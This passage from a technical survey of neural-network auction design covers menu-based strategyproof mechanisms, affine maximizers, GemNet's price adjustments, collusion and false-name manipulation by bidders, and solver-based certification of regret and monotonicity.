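where αₖ·b is the reported value of option k. Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise revenue. If it used the bidder's exact choice, a tiny price increase would always seem to pay, because the gradient doesn't register the few buyers who would switch to something cheaper. So during training, the program spreads each bidder's choice over the options, with weights

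zₖ = exp(τuₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τuⱼ)

where uₖ is the bidder's gain from option k. A price increase now visibly moves some weight to other options. As training goes on, τ rises and the weights come closer to a real choice. The finished auction uses the exact maximum, so the approximation can cost revenue but can't give anyone a reason to lie. Training also needs no search for misreports.

Adding up the values of single items doesn't work for goods that belong together, such as a left and a right shoe. The seller must then price bundles, and 50 items form more than 10¹⁵ of them. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) offers a menu in which each option is a lottery over a few bundles. Its network turns a few starting points into bundles step by step, much as image generators turn random noise into pictures, and training adjusts the starting points and the price of each option. With one bidder and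 50 to 150 items, the menus earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as simpler strategyproof menus. When each option could contain only one bundle, revenue fell by up to 52.7 per cent. Nobody knows the best possible revenue in these auctions, so the menus could still be far below it.

### Weights and bonuses for several bidders

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids. But as with the earlier discount, two bidders may choose the same item. An affine maximizer auction avoids this by choosing one outcome for everybody. It generalises the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. VCG picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part.

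An affine maximizer also multiplies each bidder's values by a weight wᵢ and adds a bonus λ(A) to each outcome A. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, give the rules as

A* = the outcome A with the highest Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ(A) + λ(A)

pₖ = (1/wₖ) · [ max over A of (Σ_{i≠k} wᵢbᵢ(A) + λ(A)) − (Σ_{i≠k} wᵢbᵢ(A*) + λ(A*)) ]

where bᵢ(A) is the value that bidder i reports for outcome A, and pₖ is bidder k's payment. The first part of the payment doesn't depend on bidder k's report. If we subtract the payment from bidder k's true value for A*, what remains is 1/wₖ times the weighted total for A*, calculated with k's true values, minus that fixed part. Bidder k therefore wants the outcome with the highest weighted total, and the auction picks exactly that outcome if k tells the truth.

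The weights and bonuses raise revenue. In an auction of one item, a bonus of 0.5 for the seller keeping it works like a minimum price of 0.5. With two bidders whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, this increases expected revenue from 0.333 to 0.417. Weights make a strong bidder pay more. If a bidder who values the item at 10 faces a rival who values it at 4, doubling the rival's weight raises the price from 4 to 8. But if the rival values it at 6, the rival wins with a weighted bid of 12 and pays 5, although the other bidder values the item more.

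Older programs checked every way of handing out the items. With n bidders and m items there are (n + 1)^m ways, or about a million for three bidders and ten items. Duan and colleagues' network, AMenuNet, instead learns a fixed-length list of allocations, along with the weights and bonuses. Each allocation gives every bidder's probability of getting each item. The network calculates all this from public descriptions of the bidders and items, without using the bids, which keeps the auction strategyproof. But a bidder who can edit their own description might be able to manipulate the result. *DiffAuction* (2026) uses the same kind of auction to sell advertisers shares of a computer-generated image, and also fixes the weights and bonuses before anyone bids.

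### When one bid reveals another bidder's valuation

When an affine maximizer sells a single item without lotteries, the winner's payment never falls when a rival bids more. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, show how much revenue this can lose. Suppose two bidders' valuations always add up to 1, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller can work out each bidder's valuation from the other's bid and charge the winner their full value, which earns 0.75 on average. A second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 earns only 0.5. Sun and colleagues prove that for other distributions, an affine maximizer without lotteries can earn an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible revenue.

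They add a charge that depends only on the other bids. In the example, each bidder could pay an extra 1 − 2b, where b is the rival's bid, whenever that is positive. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who faces a bid of 0.2 then pays 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The bidder can't change the extra charge by lying, so the auction stays strategyproof. But if the pattern doesn't hold exactly and the bidder's valuation is only 0.7, they lose 0.1 by taking part. Sun and colleagues penalise such losses in training and offer a step after training that removes them.

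*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) starts from a rule that gives a single item to whichever bidder adds most to expected revenue. When valuations are correlated, a higher bid also changes what the seller expects the rivals to pay, so a bidder can lose the item by bidding more. Guo and colleagues train a very small network to imitate the rule. The network is too simple to copy most of these irregularities, and a solver checks for any that remain and repairs them. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In the main tests, revenue averaged 0.26 per cent below an upper bound for all strategyproof auctions, compared with 2.7 per cent below it for a version of RegretNet that the same method had made strategyproof.

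### GemNet: separate menus that fit together

GemNet (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) learns a separate menu for each bidder. One network proposes bundles, which can include chances of getting an item, and another sets their prices. Both take only the other bidders' bids as input. A menu usually has 300 options, or 1,000 when there are more than five items. Training raises revenue and penalises choices that would sell an item twice, but a small share of such clashes remains.

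The seller can't settle a clash by giving each bidder half a chance of the item. What bidder 1 gets would then depend on bidder 2's choice, which depends on bidder 2's menu, which depends on bidder 1's bid. Bidder 1 could gain from a false bid that makes the item too expensive for bidder 2. GemNet instead adjusts the prices before the auction starts:

1. Lay a grid over the possible valuations, for instance with values 0.01 apart.
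2. Fix the other bidders' bids at one grid point, which also fixes bidder 1's menu.
3. For every valuation on the grid that bidder 1 might have, work out what the others would choose, and mark the options on bidder 1's menu that would sell an item twice.
4. Find the smallest total price change that makes bidder 1 prefer an unmarked option at each of these valuations.
5. Repeat this for every grid point of the other bids, and then for the next bidder.

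Suppose bidder 1 values two items at 0.8 and 0.5, and their menu offers the first for 0.50, the second for 0.40 and the pair for 0.85. Bidder 1 would choose the pair and gain 0.45. If bidder 2 takes the first item, bidder 1 can have only the second, for a gain of 0.10. Raising the price of the first item to 0.72 and of the pair to 1.22 reduces the gain from either to 0.08, so bidder 1 now chooses the second item by a margin of 0.02.

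The same price list has to work for every valuation bidder 1 might have, and changing one price can alter bidder 1's choice at many of them. Step 4 therefore needs an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables record which permitted option bidder 1 prefers at each valuation. A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until bidder 1 chooses nothing.

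#### From the grid to every possible bid

Real bids fall between grid points, so GemNet also needs a limit on how much can change over such a short distance. A Lipschitz constant L provides this. If every input to a network moves by at most d, the outputs move by at most L·d. With a grid spacing of ε, every bid is within ε/2 of a grid point. The integer program therefore makes the favourite option lead all others by at least

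s = Lₐ(m·v_max·ε + mε²/2) + Lₚε + ε

where Lₐ and Lₚ are the constants for the bundle and price networks, m is the number of items, and v_max is the highest possible value of an item. If no option's gain can change by more than s/2 between a grid point and the bids around it, the favourite stays the same. A second margin leaves a small part of each item unallocated, because the probabilities within an option can shift slightly too.

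The printed margin looks too small for three or more items with additive values. The proof allows a bundle's value to change by only ε/2 when the bidder's valuation moves off the grid, but if each of m items gains ε/2, the bundle gains mε/2. The margin is still sufficient for two items, because only differences between options matter. Multiplying the last term by m would correct the margin for auctions with more items. Without the correction, GemNet could allocate the same item to two bidders at some bids, and the proof of strategyproofness wouldn't cover whatever the seller did to resolve the conflict.

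The grid also makes GemNet slow to compute. For two bidders and two items, 100 values per item give 10,000 integer programs. At first, they took an average of 2.7 hours each, or about three years in total. About two-thirds of the programs were unnecessary because the menus were already compatible. Wang and colleagues shortened the others by keeping most of the original choices, ignoring options too expensive for anyone to want, and using fewer grid points where the network changes slowly. The remaining 3,527 programs took about a second each. But each added bidder or item multiplies the number of grid points.

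### How much revenue strategyproofness costs

Wang and colleagues compared average revenue for valuations uniform between 0 and 1:

| Bidders, items | VCG | Each item sold separately | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2, 5 | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3, 3 | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
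| 3, 5 | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

The last column gives the revenue of the better of the two networks, calculated with truthful bids, so it counts regret as revenue. Another test from the same paper shows how much this can matter. Three bidders want one item, and each valuation comes from the range 0 to 3 with probability 3/4 and from 3 to 8 otherwise. Myerson's auction is optimal here and earns 2.368. GemNet earned 2.346, but the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer appeared to earn 2.531, 7 per cent more than the optimum, even though its estimated regret was only 0.008.

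GemNet's result for three bidders and five items needs an independent check. It is 12 per cent above AMenuNet's, while the other gaps are between 1 and 3 per cent. A seller with ten items could sell them in two of these five-item auctions and earn about 6.25. That is more than the 6.18 that You and colleagues measured for RegretFormer with three bidders and ten items, even though RegretFormer's figure comes with high regret.

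The optimum is also known for one small auction with two bidders and two items, in which each item is worth 3 to a bidder with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise. The best strategyproof auction earns 7.477. GemNet matched it, while AMenuNet earned 7.070. Selling the items separately by Myerson's method would earn 7.40. Wang and colleagues list this last figure as 5.46, apparently by mistake, which greatly overstates the advantage of a joint auction.

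*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the revenue of any strategyproof auction. The method replaces the rule against profitable lies with a penalty in the calculation for each possible lie. If the penalties meet a balance condition that makes all the bidders' payments cancel out, the result is a proven upper bound on revenue. A neural network searches for the penalties that give the lowest bound. For two bidders and two items with uniform valuations, the bound was 0.944 with ten grid values per item and 0.892 with fifty.

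GemNet earned 0.876 in this comparison, so it is at most 1.8 per cent below the optimum. With three bidders, it earned 1.079, which is 3.7 per cent below the ceiling of 1.120. The GemNet paper's text gives 0.898 for two bidders and two items, but that figure conflicts with the paper's own table and cannot be correct because it is above the ceiling. RegretNet's 0.908 is also above the ceiling, so no strategyproof auction could earn it. However, the 0.878 that Dütting and colleagues first reported for RegretNet and its 1.111 with three bidders are both below the relevant ceilings, so the ceilings don't show that those figures are inflated.

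All the designs in the next table are strategyproof, but they suit different sellers:

| Design | Bidders and valuations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RochetNet | One bidder whose item values add up, or who wants only one item | Doesn't handle competing bidders |
| BundleFlow | One bidder with any values for bundles | Only a few bundles per option |
| AMenuNet | Several bidders | 1 to 3 per cent less revenue than GemNet in most uniform tests, and possibly far less when valuations are correlated |
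| Affine maximizer with extra charges | Several bidders with correlated valuations | Truthful bidders may lose by taking part |
| Guo and colleagues | Several bidders for one item, or for copies if each wants one | Only very small networks |
| GemNet | Several bidders whose item values add up, or who each want one item | Price adjustments on a rapidly growing grid |

Menus can also be useful outside auctions. *MenuNet* (2026) applies them to matching markets, which assign people to places in institutions, and is strategyproof by construction.

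### What strategyproofness leaves out

These guarantees assume that bidders care only about average value minus price. Suppose a menu offers an item for 0.70 or a 50 per cent chance of it for 0.15. A bidder who values the item at 1 gains 0.30 from the first option and 0.35 on average from the second, so the program picks the lottery. A bidder who dislikes risk may prefer the certain purchase, and can get it by claiming to value the item at 1.2.

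The guarantees also cover only one bidder acting alone under one name. Suppose Gina offers 10 for a pair of items and nothing for either one alone. Hugo values the first item at 4, and Iris values the second at 4. The seller uses VCG:

| Bids from Hugo and Iris | Winner | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Gina | Gina pays 8 |
| 10 and 4 | Hugo and Iris | Hugo pays 6, Iris pays 0 |
| 10 and 10 | Hugo and Iris | Both pay 0 |

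With truthful bids, Gina pays 8 because Hugo and Iris would otherwise have received items worth 8 to them in total. If only Hugo lies, he pays 6 for an item worth 4 to him, so he gains nothing by lying alone, as strategyproofness promises. If Hugo and Iris both bid 10, Hugo pays nothing because his presence doesn't reduce the others' total. Without him, the highest total would be 10, from either Gina or Iris, and with him, Iris's item still counts for 10. The same reasoning applies to Iris, so revenue falls from 8 to 0.

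Hugo and Iris have to trust each other, because if Hugo goes back to bidding 4 while Iris bids 10, he still wins for free but she pays 6. A single bidder using two names doesn't have this problem. Suppose Hugo and Iris are two names for one bidder who values each item at 4. If that bidder offers 8 for the pair under one name, Gina wins. Bidding 10 for one item under each name instead gets the bidder both items for free, a gain of 8.

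An affine maximizer with all weights at 1, all bonuses at 0 and every outcome on its list is exactly this auction, so AMenuNet's guarantee doesn't rule out such attacks. Bonuses can limit the damage. If the seller adds a bonus of 3 for each unsold item, Hugo and Iris each pay 3 when they both bid 10, and with a bonus of 4 they gain nothing. But a seller who doesn't know their valuations may set the bonus too low, and raising it turns away more buyers who bid honestly.

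Extra charges for correlated bidders give a group another way to cheat. In the earlier example, the bidder with a valuation of 0.8 pays 0.8 when the rival truthfully bids 0.2. If the rival helps by bidding 0.5 instead, the extra charge disappears and the price falls to 0.5. The rival still loses the auction and pays nothing.

If no bid could change the prices, bidders could not lower them by colluding or using false names, but the seller would lose the benefit of competition. With one item and two bidders whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is about 0.58 and earns 0.385 on average, compared with 0.417 for the best auction.

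Learned defences against these attacks are rare. *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem* (2022) describes one from 2019, in which Sakurai and colleagues adapted RegretNet to resist bids made under false names. They added a penalty to the training loss for violations of false-name-proofness. Like RegretNet's penalty on regret, this does not guarantee that the trained auction is free of violations. No one appears to have published a learned auction designed to resist collusion.

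A tester can still search for both kinds of attack. For collusion, the search treats two bidders as one attacker who chooses both bids and whose gain is the sum of theirs. For false names, the tester adds an extra bidder whose items and payments count as the attacker's. In the example with Gina, the search has to start from many random pairs of bids, because raising both bids slightly above 4 changes neither the winner nor the attackers' payments.

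## Verifying a trained mechanism and repairing it

RegretNet has no fixed menus to rule out profitable lies, and a search can find such lies but cannot prove that there are none. For small networks, an optimisation program called a solver can prove a limit on how much a bidder can gain by lying. It rules out whole regions of bids at once by showing that no bid in a region beats the best one found so far.

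### Turning a network into a program for a solver

The method needs a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit receives a bid b between 0 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, 2b − 1)

A linear program can't contain this rule, because its graph bends at b = 0.5. A mixed-integer program can, because some of its variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Write z for 2b − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1, and add a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. Four conditions then fix the output:

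y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ δ,  y ≤ z + (1 − δ)

If δ is 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If δ is 1, y must equal z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. For a unit whose sum z ranges from l to u, the last two conditions become y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The solver receives such conditions for every unit in the network. It keeps the bidder's true valuation and the rivals' bids fixed, and looks for the bid with the highest utility. It can't try every combination of switch settings, since even 128 units have more than 10³⁸ combinations. So it first lets the switches take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. With δ = 0.5, the unit above could output 0.5 for a bid of 0.5, although its real output is 0. This looser problem still allows everything the network can do, so its highest utility is never below the true maximum.

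The solver then sets one switch to 0 and to 1, solves both versions, and repeats this with further switches. It drops a branch when its upper limit falls below the utility of the best bid found so far. When no branches remain, that bid is the best misreport. If a tester stops the solver early, the highest remaining limit still gives certified regret, an upper bound on what the bidder could gain.

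### The first certified auctions

Curry and colleagues first applied this method to learned auctions in 2020. They had to change RegretNet because some of its steps have no exact form in a mixed-integer program. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn the allocation network's scores into probabilities. They replaced it with sparsemax, which picks the probabilities closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. Suppose the scores for an item are 1.0 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and −0.5 for leaving it unsold. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax in this case subtracts 0.3 from each score and sets negative results to zero, giving 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, a solver can represent it exactly.

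The payment rule caused more trouble. To guarantee individual rationality, RegretNet charges each bidder a fraction of the reported value of what they get. The fraction, the allocation and the bid all change during the search, so the payment multiplies variables together, which a linear program can't do. Curry and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- Keep the payment rule and use a solver that can handle products of variables. The guarantee survives, but the search can take much longer.
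- Let the network output a payment directly, and penalise it in training for charging bidders more than their goods are worth to them. They stabilised this training by having the network imitate an ordinary RegretNet. About 5 per cent of test profiles still had an overcharge, but none exceeded 0.0083.

During training, they also encouraged each unit to stay either on or off for all bids. A unit that never changes needs no switch, so the solver has less to do. The table gives their results for valuations uniform between 0 and 1, with regret and solving time for the first bidder.

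| Bidders, items | Payment limit | Training for steady units | Revenue | Estimated regret | Certified regret | Seconds per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Built in | No | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
| 1, 2 | Built in | Yes | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1, 2 | Learned | Yes | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2, 2 | Built in | No | 0.876 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| 2, 2 | Built in | Yes | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
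| 2, 2 | Learned | Yes | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

Estimated regret was between 53 and 84 per cent of certified regret across all the networks and bidders. In the fifth row, for example, the gradient search found an average of 0.008 and the solver 0.013. Curry and colleagues ran the search on 3,000 profiles and the solver on 1,000 others, but the difference is about ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without both figures for the same profiles, we can't tell on which profiles the search failed. The search also started only from truthful bids, and using many random starts might have reduced the difference.

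Curry and colleagues describe regrets of this size as usually less than 1 per cent of a bidder's highest possible utility, which is 2. These regrets are a larger share of what a bidder gains by telling the truth. The two items are worth at most 1.33 on average to the winners and the auction collects 0.874, which leaves at most 0.23 for each bidder. A regret of 0.013 is therefore at least 5 per cent of a truthful bidder's average gain. Regret was also uneven, and was around 0.1 in a few profiles.

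Each certificate covers one bidder in one profile. At 5.8 seconds each, 1,000 certificates take about 1.6 hours. With two bidders and three items, a certificate took 161 seconds on average, so 1,000 would take almost two days. Extra bidders add less time than extra items because the solver varies only one bidder's bids. With three bidders and two items, a certificate took 5 seconds. The largest auction certified had three bidders and three items, and took 72 seconds. All these times are from a desktop processor. More recent designs are even harder to certify, because attention layers like RegretFormer's multiply signals together and use softmax. Kong and colleagues study a trained auction by altering its internal features and observing how allocations, payments and incentives change. They present this as a complement to certification, since it gives no upper bound.

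### From a thousand profiles to all of them

The next auction will have a profile that the tester never certified. If the tested profiles are a random sample from the same distribution, statistics can extend the result to the average over all profiles. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem, gives a limit that holds with 95 per cent confidence:

true mean ≤ sample mean + r√(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

Here n is the number of profiles and r is the range of possible regrets. For two items worth up to 1 each, r is 2. With 1,000 profiles and a sample mean of 0.013, the margin is 0.077, so the tester can conclude only that mean regret is at most 0.090.

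The certified regrets in this example have a standard deviation s of only 0.015, and a variance-based limit, called an empirical Bernstein bound, takes advantage of that:

true mean ≤ sample mean + s√(2 ln(2/0.05) / n) + 7r ln(2/0.05) / (3(n − 1))

The second term is 0.0013 and the third is 0.0172, which gives a limit of about 0.032. Nearly all of the margin comes from the third term, which allows for rare profiles with very high regret. Some such allowance is unavoidable because a sample can miss these profiles. If 0.3 per cent of profiles had a regret of 2, they would add 0.006 to the mean, but a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5 per cent of the time.

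If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, testing 10,000 profiles lowers Hoeffding's limit to 0.037 and the variance-based limit to 0.015, and takes about 16 hours of solving per bidder. The tester can also bound the share of profiles with large regret. If none of 1,000 certified regrets exceeds 0.1, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 0.3 per cent of all profiles have a regret above 0.1.

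These formulas require certified regret, because when applied to the gains found by a gradient search, they limit only the average gain that the search would find. They also require fresh profiles, because a designer who trains a network to have low regret on certain profiles, or uses them to pick the best of several networks, has fitted the network to those profiles.

The theorem that Dütting and colleagues prove about new valuations does cover fitted networks, because it holds for every network of a given shape at once. With probability at least 1 − q,

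mean regret ≤ mean regret on the training sample + 2Δ + C√(log(1/q) / L)

where L is the number of training profiles, C is an unspecified constant, and for bidders whose item values add up, Δ is at most a constant times

√( H · d · log(L · W · max(K, mn)) / L )

H is the number of hidden layers, K the number of units in each, d the number of weights, W a limit on the sum of their absolute values, m the number of items and n the number of bidders. The theorem assumes that no bundle is worth more than 1, that the auction is individually rational, and that the sample regret comes from the exact best misreports.

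The limit is too loose to use for RegretNet's own experiments. For two bidders and two items, the allocation and payment networks each have two hidden layers of 100 units, or about 22,000 weights in total, and Dütting and colleagues trained them on 640,000 profiles. Even if W and the missing constant were both 1, Δ would be about 1.1, while regret can never exceed 1. A tester with a finished network learns much more from 1,000 fresh certificates.

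In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) instead estimate the ε in ε-BIC, which is the most that a bidder with any valuation could gain from a single lie, on average over the other bidders' valuations. Because ε is a maximum, a rare kind of bidder with a very profitable lie can determine it while barely affecting mean regret.

Their procedure tries pairs of true and false valuations on a grid, averages each lie's gain over N sampled sets of rival valuations, and takes the largest average. They then add a margin for sampling error:

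2√((2d/N) · ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/q) / 2N)

In this formula, d measures how complicated the possible utility functions are, n is again the number of bidders, and utilities lie between −1 and 1. The margin is wide even for simple mechanisms. It is 0.28 with d = 10, two bidders, 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence.

The grid also adds error, because a bidder's utility can jump where a slightly higher bid starts to win. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a first-price auction in which a bidder values the item at 1 and the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best lie gains almost 0.30, but the best bid on the grid gains 0.25. If the rival bids are all between 0.775 and 0.85, bidding just above 0.85 gains almost 0.15, but no bid on the grid gains anything. The guarantee therefore requires that such jumps don't cluster. It also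 requires independent valuations, although a weaker version that averages over the bidder's own valuation does not. Balcan and colleagues prove that the jumps are spread out enough in several hand-designed auctions, including first-price and generalised second-price auctions, but they don't apply the method to neural networks.

Samples can't measure the worst case over all profiles. To show that no participant can ever gain by lying, a tester has to analyse the rule itself.

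### Proving that a higher bid never loses

That proof is much simpler for an auction of one item. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, the solver only has to check that a winner would still win after raising their bid.

Guo and colleagues do this for bidders with correlated valuations. Their network takes all the bids and gives each bidder a score, with another score for keeping the item, and the highest score wins. The solver works with two copies of the network that receive the same bids from everyone except bidder i. Bidder i bids b in one copy and b′, which is at least as high, in the other. The solver then looks for

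the largest b′ − b such that i wins with b, and j wins with b′

Here j is another bidder or the option to keep the item. With n bidders there are n² such programs, or 25 for five bidders. If none of them yields a gap above zero, no bidder can lose by bidding more. Unlike Curry's certificates, this result covers every bid profile, up to the solver's numerical precision.

Suppose the mechanism fails the check because, when the rival bids are fixed at certain values, the network gives bidder 1 the item for bids from 0.40 to 0.50 and for bids above 0.56, but not in between. If winners pay the lowest winning bid and bidder 1 values the item at 0.53, they get nothing by bidding truthfully. By bidding 0.45, they win, pay 0.40 and gain 0.13.

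The solver's output includes the bids at which the rule fails, so the designer can use them for further training. Guo and colleagues add a penalty whenever bidder i's share of the item falls as the bid rises:

λ · max(0, shareᵢ(b) − shareᵢ(b′))

During training, λ is 1,000 and the network divides the item into shares so that the penalty changes smoothly. If the fault remains after training, the rule is repaired when the auction runs. With the other bids fixed, the solver finds the highest bid at which the provisional winner would still lose, which is 0.56 in the example, and this bid becomes a minimum price. A bid of 0.45 then no longer wins, and the seller keeps the item.

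The repair is safe because the minimum price depends only on the other bids, and because raising a price cannot cause the item to be sold twice. For the same reasons, the seller can raise the price further if a higher one would earn more on average from that bidder. The winner pays the highest of three prices: the lowest bid that wins under the network, the minimum from the repair, and the most profitable price above the network's price. The allocation determines the payments, so the designer needs no payment network.

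### How well the repaired auctions perform

Guo and colleagues tested 65 distributions of correlated valuations. Forty were random, seven came from magic squares, 12 were designed to be difficult, three came from records of real auctions, and three were smooth formulas. The average gaps of 0.26 and 2.7 per cent given earlier cover only 17 of these distributions, all with two bidders. The table gives the average gap to the same upper bound for each number of bidders.

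| Bidders | Distributions | Guo and colleagues | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with best minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.78% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The verified RegretNet is a version whose allocation network passed the same check. Guo and colleagues discarded its payment network and recomputed the payments. With four or five bidders, it earned less than a second-price auction, which needs no training. They trained it for the same number of steps as their method and did little tuning, so more training or tuning might improve it. RegretNet also learns from sampled valuations alone, whereas their method requires the whole distribution.

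On the three distributions from real auctions, the average gap was 2.0 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the second-price auction. This evidence is limited because the eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions in which the same two people bid, and all three use recorded bids as if they were true valuations. On the electricity market data, the gap was 5.3 per cent.

Retraining and repair were rarely necessary. With two bidders, the first trained network passed the check on every distribution except two that Guo and colleagues had built to mislead the method. With more bidders, at least six of every ten networks passed, so the designer could train again if one failed. Guo and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of the two misleading distributions. The best networks that used repair earned 2 to 3 per cent more than the best that needed no repair. Some of that difference is probably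 luck, because they picked the highest of many noisy results, and one of those results is above the upper bound.

The networks have to be very small. Guo and colleagues use two layers of 20 units, and each of their 100 runs took between a few minutes and six hours, including the time to measure revenue. The verified RegretNet has two layers of 50 units, and checking it with five bidders took between 21 and 100 minutes.

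The method also covers sales of identical copies when each bidder wants only one. In tests with two copies, revenue averaged 0.67 per cent below the upper bound. The solver has to compare every set of winners that includes a bidder with every set that doesn't, so five bidders require 275 programs instead of 25. The method can't verify a RegretNet that sells two different items to the same bidder, because the bidder can misreport two values, and checking that a higher bid never turns a win into a loss is no longer enough.

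Guo and colleagues also suggest that a tester could train a small network to imitate any mechanism, even one that exists only as computer code, and then verify the network. This is risky because, in their own results, the networks usually pass the check even though the rule they imitate fails it. A tester who verified such a network would then approve a mechanism that participants can exploit. The proof is valid only if the designer runs the network instead of the original mechanism.

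### What each guarantee covers

The table compares these guarantees with gradient search and with the menus from the previous section. An "informed bidder" acts alone and knows the other bids.

| Method | What it proves | For which inputs | Against whom | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | That some lies pay, never that none do | Tested profiles | Informed bidder | Minutes to days |
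| Curry and colleagues | Upper limit on regret | One profile at a time | Informed bidder | 6 seconds per profile for a small auction, 161 with a third item |
| Certificates with a statistical bound | Upper limit on mean regret, with 95 per cent confidence | Profiles from the tested distribution | Informed bidder | At least 1,000 certificates for a useful limit |
| Dütting and colleagues | Mean regret approaches regret on the sample as data grow | Profiles from the training distribution | Informed bidder | Too loose at present sample sizes |
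| Balcan and colleagues | Upper limit on the average gain from a lie, at a chosen confidence | Any true valuation, with rivals from the sampled distribution | Bidder who doesn't know the other bids | Hand-written auctions so far |
| Guo and colleagues | No lie pays | All bids | Informed bidder | Tiny networks, and one item or identical copies |
| Menus | No lie pays | All bids | Informed bidder | Restricted designs, or GemNet's price adjustments before the sale |

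None of these methods covers collusion, false names or bids meant to influence later training. A tester could extend Curry's program to two colluding bidders, but the solver would then have to vary twice as many bids, so it would probably be slow for more than two items.

The table lists no method for planners trained by reinforcement learning, and neither does An and Du's comparison of ways to guarantee truthfulness. That comparison concentrates on auctions, so relevant work may exist elsewhere. The theorem behind the robust planner comes closest, but only experiments support its use for taxes. An auction certificate needs a single copy of the network, but to certify a ten-year tax in the same way, the solver would need the rules of the simulated economy and the other workers' responses at each of 1,000 steps, as well as every random event.

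Proofs of narrower properties are more realistic. For a single round of Democratic AI, trying every combination of contributions already gives an exact answer. If a tax planner were a small ReLU network, a solver could check whether it ever sets a lower rate on a higher income bracket. A planner that passed would give workers no reason to alternate between high and low incomes while the rates stay the same. They could still gain by moving income into a year with lower rates, so the tester would also have to limit how much the planner can change rates from year to year.
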